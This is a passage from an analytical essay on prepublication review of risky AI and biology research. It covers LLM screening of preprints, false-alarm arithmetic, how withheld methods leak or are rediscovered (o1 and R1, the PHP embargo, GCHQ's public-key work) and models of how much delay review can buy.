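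OpenAI misjudged which part of GPT-2 was risky. It worried that people would misuse the weights, but the paper it published on the first day probably sped up the field far more than the weights could have.

### Screening for harm

Predicting harm is harder to study than predicting success, because hardly any papers have clearly led to a disaster. Wen and colleagues could train their system on thousands of ideas whose results they knew. Nobody has a similar collection of papers that turned out to be dangerous, so it is difficult to train a human or AI reviewer, or even to check whether one is any good. The experts on the US biosecurity board split 12 to 6 over Fouchier's bird flu paper, and there is still no agreement on which side judged the risk correctly.

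Reviewers cannot rely on authors to recognise risky ideas for them. In the survey by Kaffee and colleagues, 77 percent of respondents thought that dual use was somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46 percent thought about it often or always. Nearly a third took no steps to prevent misuse.

Software can at least read everything. Sharma and colleagues took 52,713 preprints that biologists had posted on bioRxiv, a public server, in 2024 and 2025, and screened them in two stages:

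1. A word filter searched the titles and abstracts for the listed microbes, techniques and policy terms. It kept 2,361 preprints, or 4.5 percent.
2. GPT-4.1 read the titles and abstracts of the 1,000 most recent of these and scored each from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria. It did this three times. A preprint with an average of 3 or more on any criterion received a flag.

The model flagged 232 of the 1,000. If it had flagged the other preprints that passed the filter at the same rate, the total would have been about 550, or 1 percent of everything on the server in that period. That is more than 25 times the rate at which the publisher of *Nature* flagged biology papers between 2005 and 2008.

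Sharma and colleagues did no large-scale check with human experts, so it is not known how many of the 232 flags were right. They did check whether the model agreed with itself, using Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Researchers usually want at least 0.80 before relying on a set of scores. With GPT-4.1, none of the 17 criteria reached that level, although one came close at 0.797. The lowest, for details of how to synthesise something, was 0.33. A second model, GPT-OSS 120B, reached 0.80 on two criteria.

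The two models also differed in how worrying they rated the preprints. On the papers that had passed the word filter, GPT-4.1's scores averaged 1.16 and GPT-OSS's averaged 0.19, so a screen using GPT-OSS would probably have raised far fewer flags.

The system did handle the easy cases correctly, giving very low scores to 500 biology preprints that had failed the word filter and even lower scores to 500 random arXiv papers. It is therefore useful for sorting large numbers of papers so that experts can start with those most likely to need attention, but it is not reliable enough to decide what happens to any of them.

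A screen like this checks only titles and abstracts, so authors could also evade it by making their abstracts vaguer. Full papers would give the software more text to search, but a word filter can still miss dangerous work that uses unfamiliar terms. For machine learning, someone would first have to decide which words to search for.

### Why most flags would be wrong

Even a good reviewer will raise mostly false alarms if dangerous papers are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a field produces 30,000 papers a year, of which 30 are dangerous. A reviewer who catches 80 percent of the dangerous papers and wrongly flags 5 percent of the harmless ones would flag 24 dangerous papers and about 1,500 harmless ones. This reviewer is probably much better than any real one.

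The reviewer catches 24 dangerous papers and misses six. There are 29,970 harmless papers, and 5 percent of those is about 1,500. So there are about 1,524 flags, and only 24 of them, or 1.6 percent, are right. In general,

share of flags that are right = (D × c) ÷ (D × c + H × f)

where D and H are the numbers of dangerous and harmless papers, c is the share of dangerous papers that the reviewer catches, and f is the share of harmless papers that the reviewer wrongly flags.

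The reviewer could look at fewer papers by using a list of sensitive topics, which might, for example, narrow the field to 3,000 papers and still cover 24 of the 30 dangerous ones. Alternatively, a second panel could check every paper the first reviewer flagged, with the same accuracy and mistakes unrelated to the first reviewer's.

| Scheme | Dangerous papers caught | Harmless papers flagged | Flags that are right | Dangerous papers missed |
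|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, all 30,000 papers | 24 | 1,500 | 1.6% | 6 |
| One reviewer, 3,000 papers on listed topics | 19 | 149 | 11% | 11 |
| All papers, then a second panel | 19 | 75 | 20% | 11 |
| Listed topics, then a second panel | 15 | 7 | 67% | 15 |

Both changes remove most false alarms, but each also lets more of the dangerous papers through. With both in place, two thirds of the flagged papers are dangerous, but half of all dangerous papers are not flagged.

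The second panel helps so much only because the example assumes its mistakes are unrelated to the first reviewer's. People with the same training may well find the same harmless papers alarming. If the panel wrongly upheld half of the false flags instead of 5 percent, about 750 harmless papers would remain flagged and only 2.5 percent of those flags would be right. On the other hand, the two NeurIPS committees flagged such different papers for ethical concerns that a second opinion would have removed most flags, perhaps including some correct ones.

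How much the false alarms matter depends on what happens to a flagged paper. If an expert only spends ten hours reading each one, about eight people working full time could deal with all 1,524, a small number for a field this size. If publication is delayed by sixty days, as Adleman's grant allowed, the delays to harmless papers would total nearly 250 years. A large scheme would therefore need a first stage that does not delay publication.

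Cryptography was easier in this respect too. The NSA had concerns about roughly one in twenty of the papers it saw. If that was the true base rate, about 46 percent of the papers flagged by the reviewer in this example would have been risky.

The calculation also assumes that papers are either dangerous or harmless, which fits concerns about misuse better than concerns about faster AI progress. Most capability papers probably speed up the field slightly, and a very few speed it up enormously. A reviewer who catches 80 percent of the important papers would still have a one in five chance of missing the Transformer paper, and that one mistake could matter more than all the reviewer's correct decisions.

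### Catching only the obvious cases

Supporters can reply that review would be useful even if it caught only blatant cases, such as a paper with working instructions for exploiting an unfixed flaw in a popular program. A reviewer who flags only blatant cases also wrongly flags fewer harmless papers. Suppose, again for illustration, that this reviewer catches only 30 percent of dangerous papers but wrongly flags just one harmless paper in a thousand. Out of 30,000 papers, 30 of them dangerous, the reviewer would catch nine dangerous papers and miss 21, while inconveniencing the researchers behind about 30 harmless ones.

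Review that catches only the obviously risky papers may still be worthwhile for preventing misuse. If a reviewer can see at once how to hurt someone with a result, a criminal with modest skills probably can too, so these papers may be among the most urgent. *TASTE* gives this view some support, because researchers agreed much more often when one of them was confident and saw a large difference between two proposals.

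Review that catches only blatant cases works less well for ideas that accelerate AI progress, because so much depends on a few ideas whose importance can take time to show. The Transformer's importance was not yet obvious when the paper was finished. By the time a conference reviewer called it important, other people were already trying to replicate it. Muon became known by winning a public contest. In both cases, much of the evidence that the idea mattered came from other people using it, which they could do only because it was public.

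A review body could try to find out sooner by running its own tests. Testing each of the 1,524 flagged papers for 40 hours on an H100, as much time as each participant had in *TasteVal*, would take about seven chips running all year. That would be affordable, and it could reveal methods whose advantage grows steadily across small models. But it would miss ideas that help only when the model is very large, and few organisations outside the leading AI companies could afford to test for those.

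## How withheld results leak

A reviewer who persuades researchers not to publish a dangerous method has stopped only the paper. Everyone who worked on the method still knows it, and their company may be using it in a product. Outsiders could learn the full method, or get a hint that saves them months of failed experiments. Sometimes they learn only that somebody has made it work, which can be enough for them to reproduce it.

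### Talk, drafts and job moves

Researchers talk about their results long before a reviewer sees a manuscript, as Fouchier did with H5N1 at a conference in Malta. A talk or a chat at a party usually gives away a hint, while a draft sent to a few friends reveals nearly everything. Early review could prevent some of these leaks if the team agreed to keep quiet from then on.

Job moves are harder to deal with. Someone who changes employers can take knowledge that a paper would leave out, such as which approaches failed. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from a research group that tracks trends in AI, lists gossip and job moves among the ways methods spread from the richest companies to smaller ones. Researchers have left OpenAI for the French company Mistral, for example, and the big companies also hire from small ones. An employer can forbid departing staff to take files,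 but they will still remember what worked. A reviewer of one paper has even less control over what its authors say in their next job.

A result is less likely to leak if fewer people know it. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows a secret has a 1 percent chance of revealing it in any month, independently of the others. With ten people, the secret has about a 30 percent chance of lasting a year. With 100 people, the chance is less than one in 100,000. The real risk per person may be far lower, but AI projects can involve many people. Even DeepSeek, which is small compared with its rivals, reportedly had 100 to 150 engineers in early 2025, according to the Second Thoughts newsletter article *China's DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race*.

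### From o1 to R1

The best-known recent case of a withheld method spreading beyond its inventors is the training of reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Developers train these models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a huge number of problems whose answers a computer can check, such as those in mathematics, and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

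- **Before September 2024:** OpenAI worked on the technique for years. Outsiders heard rumours of projects called Q* and Strawberry, and DeepSeek published papers that showed it was interested in the same direction.
- **September 2024:** OpenAI announced o1, the first reasoning model. It did not publish the method, and it showed users only a summary of the model's chain of thought.
- **December 2024:** DeepSeek released V3, a conventional language model that it used as the starting point for R1.
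- **January 2025:** DeepSeek released R1's weights, along with a paper that described much of the recipe. Users could read R1's whole chain of thought.
- **September 2025:** *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the paper.

Early users mostly found R1 a little weaker than o1, but for many tasks it was well ahead of anything from other companies. Second Thoughts guesses that DeepSeek did not start serious work on R1 until after OpenAI announced o1, which would have given DeepSeek at most four months.

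Dan Hendrycks, an AI researcher, argued that DeepSeek got most of what it needed from OpenAI's announcement, which proved that reinforcement learning could make language models reason extremely well. He thought that further details, including which approaches were dead ends, had probably leaked through conversations in San Francisco. He said a team with the right idea could replicate o1 in a few months. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote around that time that "it is (relatively) easy to copy something that you know works". Nobody has shown which of the details Hendrycks described reached DeepSeek, so its engineers may have worked out more for themselves than he suggests.

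Copying was also cheap. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, pointed out that the technique was so new that nobody had used much computing power on it yet, so several companies with a good conventional model could afford to try it. DeepSeek later said that training R1 cost $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Those figures probably leave out many experiments. A secret method may be easiest to copy just after it first appears, before its inventors have scaled it up.

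Releasing o1 revealed a lot about the idea behind it, because anyone with access could see that the model solved harder problems and took longer over them. To keep that idea quiet, a reviewer would have needed the power to delay the launch. Many other methods would not be visible in the product. A chatbot's answers do not reveal whether its makers trained it with Muon or AdamW, so a company could probably sell access to a model for years without its customers discovering the optimizer.

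The secrecy ended completely when DeepSeek published R1. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, said that almost all work on reinforcement learning for language models in 2025 might have drawn on R1 in some way. Prepublication review at OpenAI would have made no difference, since OpenAI had never published the method. A reviewer would also have needed authority over DeepSeek, which was in another country and had good commercial reasons to publish.

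### Whether the secret held until the launch

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, draws nearly the opposite lesson from o1. He heard from a source he considers credible that OpenAI had been holding back the advances behind it for a while. Its employees believed other leading companies had made similar progress, but those companies were well behind. On this account, the secret held up surprisingly well despite rumours and press reports. Competitors weren't sure the idea mattered, so they didn't try very hard to copy it until they could use o1 and see how good it was.

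This is second-hand information from one anonymous person, but it helps with a puzzle raised in Second Thoughts about why nobody had built a reasoning model earlier if DeepSeek could do it so quickly and cheaply. Hendrycks said in early 2025 that it was safe to assume almost every leading company had something as good as o1 internally. That doesn't contradict Greenblatt, because those companies had already had about four months to react to the launch.

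If Greenblatt is right, a company can protect a method for some time, provided it also hides what the method can do. This is difficult for a business, because it can't sell a product it is hiding. Reviewers should also be sceptical when researchers say that withholding an idea is pointless because competitors already have it. OpenAI's staff apparently believed this about reasoning models and were wrong.

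### Training on a rival's answers

A company can also train its own model on answers collected from another company's model, a practice often called distillation. This gives the copier some of the original model's abilities, but not the method behind them. Anthropic has accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models.

Epoch AI says the evidence on how much distillation helps is patchy, but guesses that it can let a company reach similar abilities with several times less computation. The copies are often worse than they first appear. DeepSeek used R1's answers to train a much smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, that scored 92.8 percent on a mathematics test, close to R1's 97.3 percent. But on a test of difficult science questions, the smaller model scored 49.1 percent and R1 scored 71.5 percent.

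Soon after R1 came out, journalists reported that OpenAI researchers thought DeepSeek had trained it on answers from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek did not publish its training data, so outsiders could not check. When *Nature*'s referees reviewed the paper, DeepSeek told them that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the underlying model had learned from web pages, which would have included some text written by other companies' AI systems.

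Sun found this answer "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the referees, said he could not be completely sure, but that other laboratories' attempts to replicate R1 suggested DeepSeek's recipe worked well enough without OpenAI's answers. The replications do not rule out that DeepSeek copied those answers, but they make it likely that the recipe explains most of R1's success, and that OpenAI lost its lead mainly because other people worked out the idea.

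Paper reviewers can do nothing about distillation. The company selling the model can, for example, hide the chain of thought, as OpenAI did, or offer its most powerful models only to selected customers. A review body would need a say over who gets access to a model as well as what its makers publish about it.

### Theft

A thief could get the full method, the code and the model weights. Second Thoughts mentions that a rogue employee could have passed OpenAI's secrets to DeepSeek, but found "zero evidence" of it. The article adds that DeepSeek's papers are too detailed for its engineers to have simply copied OpenAI's work.

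Reviewers cannot guard a company's computers, though they could insist on better security before risky work continues. A central review body could also make theft more tempting, because it would collect the papers that experts had judged most dangerous. Reviewers of the H5N1 manuscripts received copies by courier and destroyed them after reading, but this would be impractical for thousands of machine learning papers a year.

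### How the PHP embargo broke

Computer security researchers have much more practice keeping secrets temporarily. Someone who finds a flaw in a program will often tell its makers privately and wait for a fix before publishing. In October 2026, an embargo of this kind was broken just before it was due to end.

The flaws were in PHP, a programming language behind about 70 percent of websites, and could let an attacker take control of a web server. According to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), OpenAI and a researcher at the security firm Calif independently reported the main flaw on 11 August. The Foundation, a non-profit that supports PHP, planned to release the fixes on 22 October. Close to 100 companies and other suppliers took part in the embargo so they could have the fixes ready for their customers.

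- **16 October:** One of the original researchers told Chainguard, a security company, that something was coming in PHP. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, says it found the flaw by itself that night with the help of an AI model. It received the full details from the group the next day.
- **17 October:** The first known attack attempts took place, as Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reports.
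- **20 October:** The flaws' reference numbers began to spread online. One of the people who posted them had heard about the flaws from a contact and did not know there was an embargo, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*.
- **21 October:** Chainguard released its fixed version of PHP about six hours before everyone else. The Foundation had already moved the official release forward by a day.

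Calif also made the mistake of publishing a video of the attack working, and copies circulated after the company deleted it, according to *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026). The Foundation complained that Chainguard's early release let attackers study the fix while most PHP users were still waiting for it.

Lorenc said he had acted because several other companies had confirmed attacks. Nils Adermann, who sits on the Foundation's board, replied that people had only been probing. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, sides with Adermann and argues that no embargo could survive if probing were enough to end it, because someone is always probing. That is a fair point about embargoes in general, but Amazon later reported that some attackers had been using the flaws before this one ended. Lorenc may have been right about the danger,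 even if he should have consulted the others before he acted.

On 21 October, companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) reports that attackers with suspected links to China gained full control of 25 servers. It's hard to know whether the leak helped the attackers, because anyone could study the fixes once they were public.

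Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, says that the embargo "largely held" and that the mass hacking he had expected did not follow at first. He suggests that the early attackers either stole the details or found the flaws independently. His overall judgement seems reasonable, because the secret lasted ten weeks and came out about two days early, when most of the work on the fixes was done.

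A leak would do more damage to an embargo on a training method, because no fix would be in development. If reviewers planned to hold back a method for three years to slow AI progress, a leak after ten weeks would eliminate nearly all of the delay.

Chainguard's discovery also suggests that people need little information to uncover a withheld result. If Lorenc's account is right, his company learned only which program had a problem, and found the flaw within hours. It helped that PHP's code is public and that a security company already has the right tools. Rebuilding a training method would usually take longer because it requires running experiments. But according to Epoch AI, a small team of academics came close to reproducing DeepMind's protein system AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, where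 one success persuades others that the effort is worthwhile.

A reviewer can keep news of a result quiet only by stopping the announcement as well as the paper. The review process itself could also reveal information. If a well-known team suddenly stops talking about a project, or a public log lists a withheld paper's topic, competitors will know what to investigate.

### How long private techniques last

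If every method leaked immediately, AI companies would all get about the same performance from the same amount of computation. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tested whether they do. They collected data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, including how much computation went into training each one and its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. They then fitted this equation:

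adjusted score = constant + b × log(computation) + period + company + remainder

The adjusted score is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, after a correction for guessing. The "period" term captures progress that all developers shared at a given time. The "company" term captures any advantage over small developers that a developer had across all its models. The remainder is specific to one model.

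Dividing a company's term by b and raising 10 to the result gives its advantage as a multiple of computation. Microsoft's term was 1.41 and b was 0.79, so a typical small developer would have needed about 60 times as much computation to get the same score. DeepSeek's advantage was only 2.3-fold. Shared progress over the whole period was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in computation.

Mertens and colleagues used the equation to explain two changes. The best model's score rose from 30 percent (Llama 2 70B) to 85 percent (GPT-4.5). The smallest model from a major developer that could score at least 15 percent also shrank, and by the end it needed about a fiftieth as much computation. The table shows how much each factor raised or lowered the adjusted score.

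| | Best model | Smallest model scoring 15 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Private technique | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Particular to the model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total (rounded) | +2.5 | +0.1 |

Techniques that companies kept private contributed little to the best models, whose developers increased their computation nearly 5,000-fold. In small models, they contributed much more, about as much as shared progress did. This suggests that some advantages stay private for a while, and that they mostly help companies make existing abilities cheaper. Mertens and colleagues point out that cheaper models put those abilities within reach of criminals with little money. Limiting access to chips might do more to slow the most advanced models than withholding research would.

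However, the study is a poor guide to the breakthroughs that a reviewer would most want to catch. Nearly all the models it covers already used the Transformer, so it offers little evidence of what withholding the Transformer would have done. Mertens and colleagues also left out ten reasoning models because they could not measure the computation such models use while answering. When they included them, computation mattered somewhat less at the frontier but was still the largest factor.

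The data also cannot show how long any one secret lasted. The equation gives each company a single fixed advantage for the whole period, so a company that kept one trick for two years would look the same as one that lost a trick every six months and replaced it with another. This advantage also includes the effects of better data, skilled engineering and training on stronger models' answers, which a reviewer of papers could do little about. For OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the estimates are too uncertain to rule out having no advantage, and the computation figures for large closed models are outsiders' guesses. To measure how quickly methods leak, researchers would need to know when each company started using each one, and the companies have little reason to tell them.

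## Independent rediscovery and how much delay review can buy

A withheld idea can become public even if nobody leaks it, because another group may find it without help. How long that takes depends on how many people are looking and how hard the idea is to find.

Different scientists often make the same discovery independently. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made separately, including calculus and the theory of natural selection. They thought a discovery became close to inevitable once a society had the knowledge it depended on. In the early 1960s the sociologist Robert Merton studied 264 such cases with Elinor Barber. Two people had made the discovery in 179 of them, and three people in 51. Merton suspected that the true number of cases was much higher, because researchers who see their result in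 someone else's paper usually drop the project, and nobody records how close they were.

A reviewer can't use these lists to estimate how likely any one result is to turn up again, because they contain only discoveries that people made at least twice, and they mix gaps of a few weeks with gaps of many years. The historian Derek de Solla Price pointed out that luck could produce a similar pattern. If 1,000 people in the dark each grab one of 1,000 apples at random, about 184 apples will have two hands on them and 61 will have three, which is close to Merton's counts. About 368 will have none. The match depends on having as many people as apples, so it proves little, but the example shows that repeated discoveries can be common while many other ideas go unfound for a long time.

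### The secret that Britain kept

Public-key cryptography is a good case for measuring the delay, because James Ellis, Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson found it in secret at GCHQ, the British agency that makes and breaks codes, and dated their papers. They called the idea "non-secret encryption".

In January 1970, Ellis argued that two people could exchange coded messages without first sharing a secret key, but he had no practical way to do it. Cocks (1973) supplied one, essentially RSA, in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'*. The receiver multiplies two secret primes and sends the product, N, to the sender. The sender raises each number in the message to the power N, divides by N and sends the remainder. Anyone who knows the two primes can easily reverse this.

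Two months later Williamson (1974), in *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field*, described a different method, which works like a box that can take two padlocks:

1. The sender locks the box and posts it.
2. The receiver adds a second padlock and posts it back.
3. The sender takes off the first padlock and posts the box again.
4. The receiver takes off the second padlock and opens the box.

In the real method, putting on a padlock means raising the message to a secret power. The two powers can be undone in either order, so neither person has to reveal theirs.

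| Idea | Inside GCHQ | In public | Head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coded messages need no shared key | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 6 years 10 months |
| A practical method using prime numbers | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, August 1977 | 3 years 9 months |
| A method using secret powers | Williamson, January 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 2 years 10 months |

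The public dates are those of Diffie and Hellman's journal article and the *Scientific American* column about RSA. Ellis's *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* dates Diffie and Hellman's paper to April 1976, which would reduce the figures in the first and third rows by seven months.

The third row also slightly overstates GCHQ's lead. Williamson's 1974 method needed three messages, while Diffie and Hellman's needed only two. Williamson wrote up a more efficient version in August 1976, in *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption*. He apologized for the delay, writing that "I have come to doubt the whole theory of non-secret encryption," and explained that he had no proof his first method was secure.

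GCHQ said nothing in public until 1997, according to the US Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*. Its work therefore stayed secret for 27 years, but the idea itself was public for the last 21 of them. Diffie accepted that GCHQ had made the discovery independently, as Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reports. The two discoveries were not identical, though. Schneier notes in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that GCHQ missed digital signatures, which later became one of the main uses of the idea.

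Public researchers were also much faster at the second step. GCHQ took nearly four years to get from Ellis's idea to Cocks's method, while public researchers took nine months to get from Diffie and Hellman's article to RSA. This is only one comparison, and either side may have been lucky. But the difference is what one would expect if publication lets more people work on a problem, and it suggests that withholding an early idea can delay the ideas that build on it.

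A delay of three to seven years would be very useful to someone trying to slow AI progress. However, machine learning has far more people looking for new methods than cryptography had in the 1970s.

### A simple model of delay

Suppose that every group outside the review system has a steady chance of finding the withheld idea, and publishes as soon as it does. Call the groups' yearly rates r₁, r₂ and so on. Leaks arrive at their own yearly rate, L. The average wait until the idea is public is then

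expected delay in years = 1 ÷ (r₁ + r₂ + … + L)

A group that finds a given method at a rate of 0.2 a year would take five years on average if it were the only one looking. Suppose ten such groups are looking for a dangerous method, and eight of them are under review. One of the eight finds it, and the reviewer withholds it. The two groups outside the system have a combined rate of 0.4 a year, so the delay averages 1 ÷ 0.4, or 2.5 years. If leaks also occur at a rate of one a year, the average delay falls to 1 ÷ 1.4 years, or about eight and a half months.

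| Groups under review, out of ten | Average delay without leaks | Average delay with one leak a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7 months | 4.3 months |
| 5 | 12 months | 6 months |
| 8 | 30 months | 8.6 months |
| 9 | 60 months | 10 months |
| 10 | no limit | 12 months |

Bringing a ninth group under review adds two and a half years of delay if nothing leaks, but only about six weeks if there is one leak a year. A scheme that covers most of the field therefore gains more from better secrecy than from signing up another group.

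Outcomes vary widely around the averages. With eight groups under review, the chance that somebody publishes within a year is 33 percent even without leaks, and 75 percent with them.

The model also makes the unrealistic assumptions that the groups search independently and that their chances of finding the idea stay the same from year to year. Machine learning researchers read the same papers, move between the same employers and buy the same chips. An idea may be nearly impossible to find until somebody publishes the last missing piece, and fairly easy afterwards. The first group to find it will often do so soon after that piece appears, when other groups are close to finding it too. In that case, review delays the idea's spread by much less than 2.5 years.

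On the other hand, the first group may have had an unusual insight that no other group is close to. Suppose half of all ideas are easy, with each group finding them at a rate of 0.35 a year, and half are hard, with a rate of 0.05. The average rate is still 0.2. But with two groups outside the review, an easy idea stays secret for about 17 months and a hard one for ten years, so the average delay rises to 5.7 years. Reviewers would want to spend most of their effort on the hard ideas but will struggle to identify them.

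### Delay for the public and delay for a rival

A group that rediscovers a method may keep it secret, as many AI companies now do. The public then knows no more than before, but another company has the method.

In the example with eight groups under review, nine other groups are looking for the idea. A ban on publishing doesn't stop them from finding it, and even without leaks, the first does so after 6.7 months on average. So the idea may stay unpublished for two and a half years while a second company uses it for most of that time. Any particular company under review waits longer, about 20 months on average, because it has to find the idea itself or read about it when one of the two outside groups publishes.

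A reviewer trying to prevent misuse mostly cares about how long review delays the public's access to a result. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it. A fraud ring that can run someone else's code is in this zone, but a leading AI company usually is not, because it could often find the result itself.

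A reviewer who wants to limit acceleration has to consider how soon companies will obtain the method. The relevant delay may be the 6.7 months until a second laboratory has it if the worry is a race between two laboratories, but the longer delays also matter if the aim is to slow the whole field.

Even the public may get an ability before the method behind it is published. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, note that developers of cheaper models with public weights have often matched expensive private ones in less than a year. They also explain why the effect of such a delay depends on what people want from a model. Someone who needs short pieces of code to be correct will eventually be satisfied with a cheap model, because accuracy can't exceed 100 percent. Someone who wants a model to work alone for as long as possible will keep finding the most expensive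 one better. By the same reasoning, review can only postpone misuse by a criminal who needs one fixed ability, but even a short delay can be valuable to a company trying to stay ahead of its competitors.

### Can AI models find the idea themselves?

AI may soon do much of the search for new methods, which would change the rates in the model. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, tested whether language models could rediscover 20 well-known algorithms, such as Dijkstra's method for finding the shortest route through a network. For each one, they trained a language model until its answers mostly stopped showing any knowledge of the algorithm, then gave it a programming problem that called for that algorithm. The language model could run code and got feedback on its failures. It succeeded if its program passed a set of tests within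 a time limit.

Three models each made 128 attempts at every algorithm for each level of help. Without hints, 11 of the 20 algorithms were recovered by at least one model. A general hint about the approach raised that number to 16, and step-by-step instructions in plain language raised it to 20. The largest model never found Strassen's method for multiplying tables of numbers without hints or with a general hint, but it succeeded in 88 percent of attempts when given the steps.

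The models recovered 11 of the 12 algorithms that a programming website rated fairly easy, and none of the six it rated harder. Feedback kept the models trying longer, but in a separate test it did not help them find any algorithm they had missed without it.

Even the attempts "without hints" included a clue, because the problem statement specified how fast the algorithm had to be. A real researcher often doesn't know that a better method exists. The models may also have retained some of what they were supposed to forget, which would make their scores too high. The forgetting could have damaged related skills, though the models' success with detailed instructions suggests that they could still program.

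The models in this test were small, with between 4 and 12 billion parameters. The results are reasonable evidence that a partial leak can let a searcher quickly find an idea it would never have found otherwise. But they are weak evidence of how often the strongest models of late 2026 would need such a hint, since those models have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

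### Proofs that arrived together

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic released a proof by its Claude model that VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI released its own later that day. The problem, open since the late 1970s, concerns the permanent, a number calculated from a square table of numbers. Its formula differs from that of the better-known determinant only in some plus and minus signs, but the determinant can be computed quickly. The proofs establish that the permanent cannot, because the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

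The two releases were 3 hours and 47 minutes apart, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026). That gap doesn't show how long review could have delayed the theorem, because a company with a finished proof can publish it within hours of a rival. OpenAI says it had its result on 6 November, though it gave no evidence. If that date is right, a reviewer who had withheld OpenAI's proof that day would have kept the theorem from the public for 17 days.

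The two proofs were only partly independent. Aaronson's first impression, in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), was that the techniques look similar, since both papers compress the calculation and then finish with the same classic kind of argument. But Anthropic's result is stronger: for an n × n table, its lower limit on the number of steps grows like exp((log n)^(4/3)), while OpenAI's grows like exp((log n)^(5/4)). 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, a report in a Chinese science newspaper, also says that the proofs share some ideas but differ in key steps.

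Both companies could draw on the same published research. Anthropic's paper cites more than a hundred works, including a manuscript by OpenAI. This may be OpenAI's August result on the permanent, a much weaker limit that noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes. Most likely, both models had become strong enough at about the same time and started from the same research, and neither company copied the other's proof. The same thing seems to have happened a month earlier. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that both companies announced on 26 October that they had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a well-known conjecture about how long some problems take to solve.

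A rumour can also set off a search. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says that on 1 September the company's staff heard that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics. They put a new model to work on all the prize problems still open. "We were curious if ours could do it too," Sam Altman wrote, as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). About 88 hours after the first agents started, a group of roughly 10,000 had solved the problem about the equations for moving fluids.

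The rumour was partly wrong. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had solved a related problem about fluids without internal friction, but not the prize problem. Buckmaster suspected that OpenAI had also known which method they were using, but OpenAI denied this, according to Scientific American. The company says it saw none of their work, but could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped to train its models. Whoever is right, a false report that the prize problem had been solved was enough to start a successful search for a solution.

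That effort cost millions of dollars, so few groups could have copied it. Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem* describes a case that needed much less money. Seyoon Ragavan, a graduate student at MIT, and Amit Sahai, a professor in Los Angeles, heard the same open question about quantum cryptography at an institute in Berkeley. Ragavan put it to an OpenAI model, and Sahai and a colleague put it to the same one. About two weeks later they submitted papers with the same result, 3 hours and 18 minutes apart. Ragavan had tried the problem without success a couple of years before. Because both teams asked the same model the same question, their searches were not really independent, and anyone else with access to the model could have done the same.

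These pairs make news because they are pairs, so they make independent rediscovery look more common than it is. When OpenAI tried the open Millennium problems in September, it solved only one, although it moved its agents off the others once that one looked promising. Claude and Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of those problems, in November after 41 days of work. Strong models don't find everything at once, even when their owners know exactly what to look for.

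A better training method would probably take longer to rediscover than a proof. A computer can check a proof as soon as it is written, but researchers have to test a training method by training models, which takes time and chips. Still, AI could speed up much of that work. If it tripled every group's rate of rediscovery in the example with eight groups under review, the average delay would fall from 30 months to 10 without leaks, and from 8.6 months to 5.5 with leaks.

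### "Someone else will publish it anyway"

Researchers who want to publish a risky result often say that another group will publish it soon anyway. Sometimes they are right, as students showed when they replicated GPT-2. If a competitor outside the reviewer's control has already submitted the same method to a conference, withholding the researchers' paper does almost nothing except deny them credit.

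But the claim is hard to check, and OpenAI's staff apparently got it wrong about reasoning models. A reviewer could ask for evidence, such as a public draft or a talk, and treat the claim as a guess if there is none.

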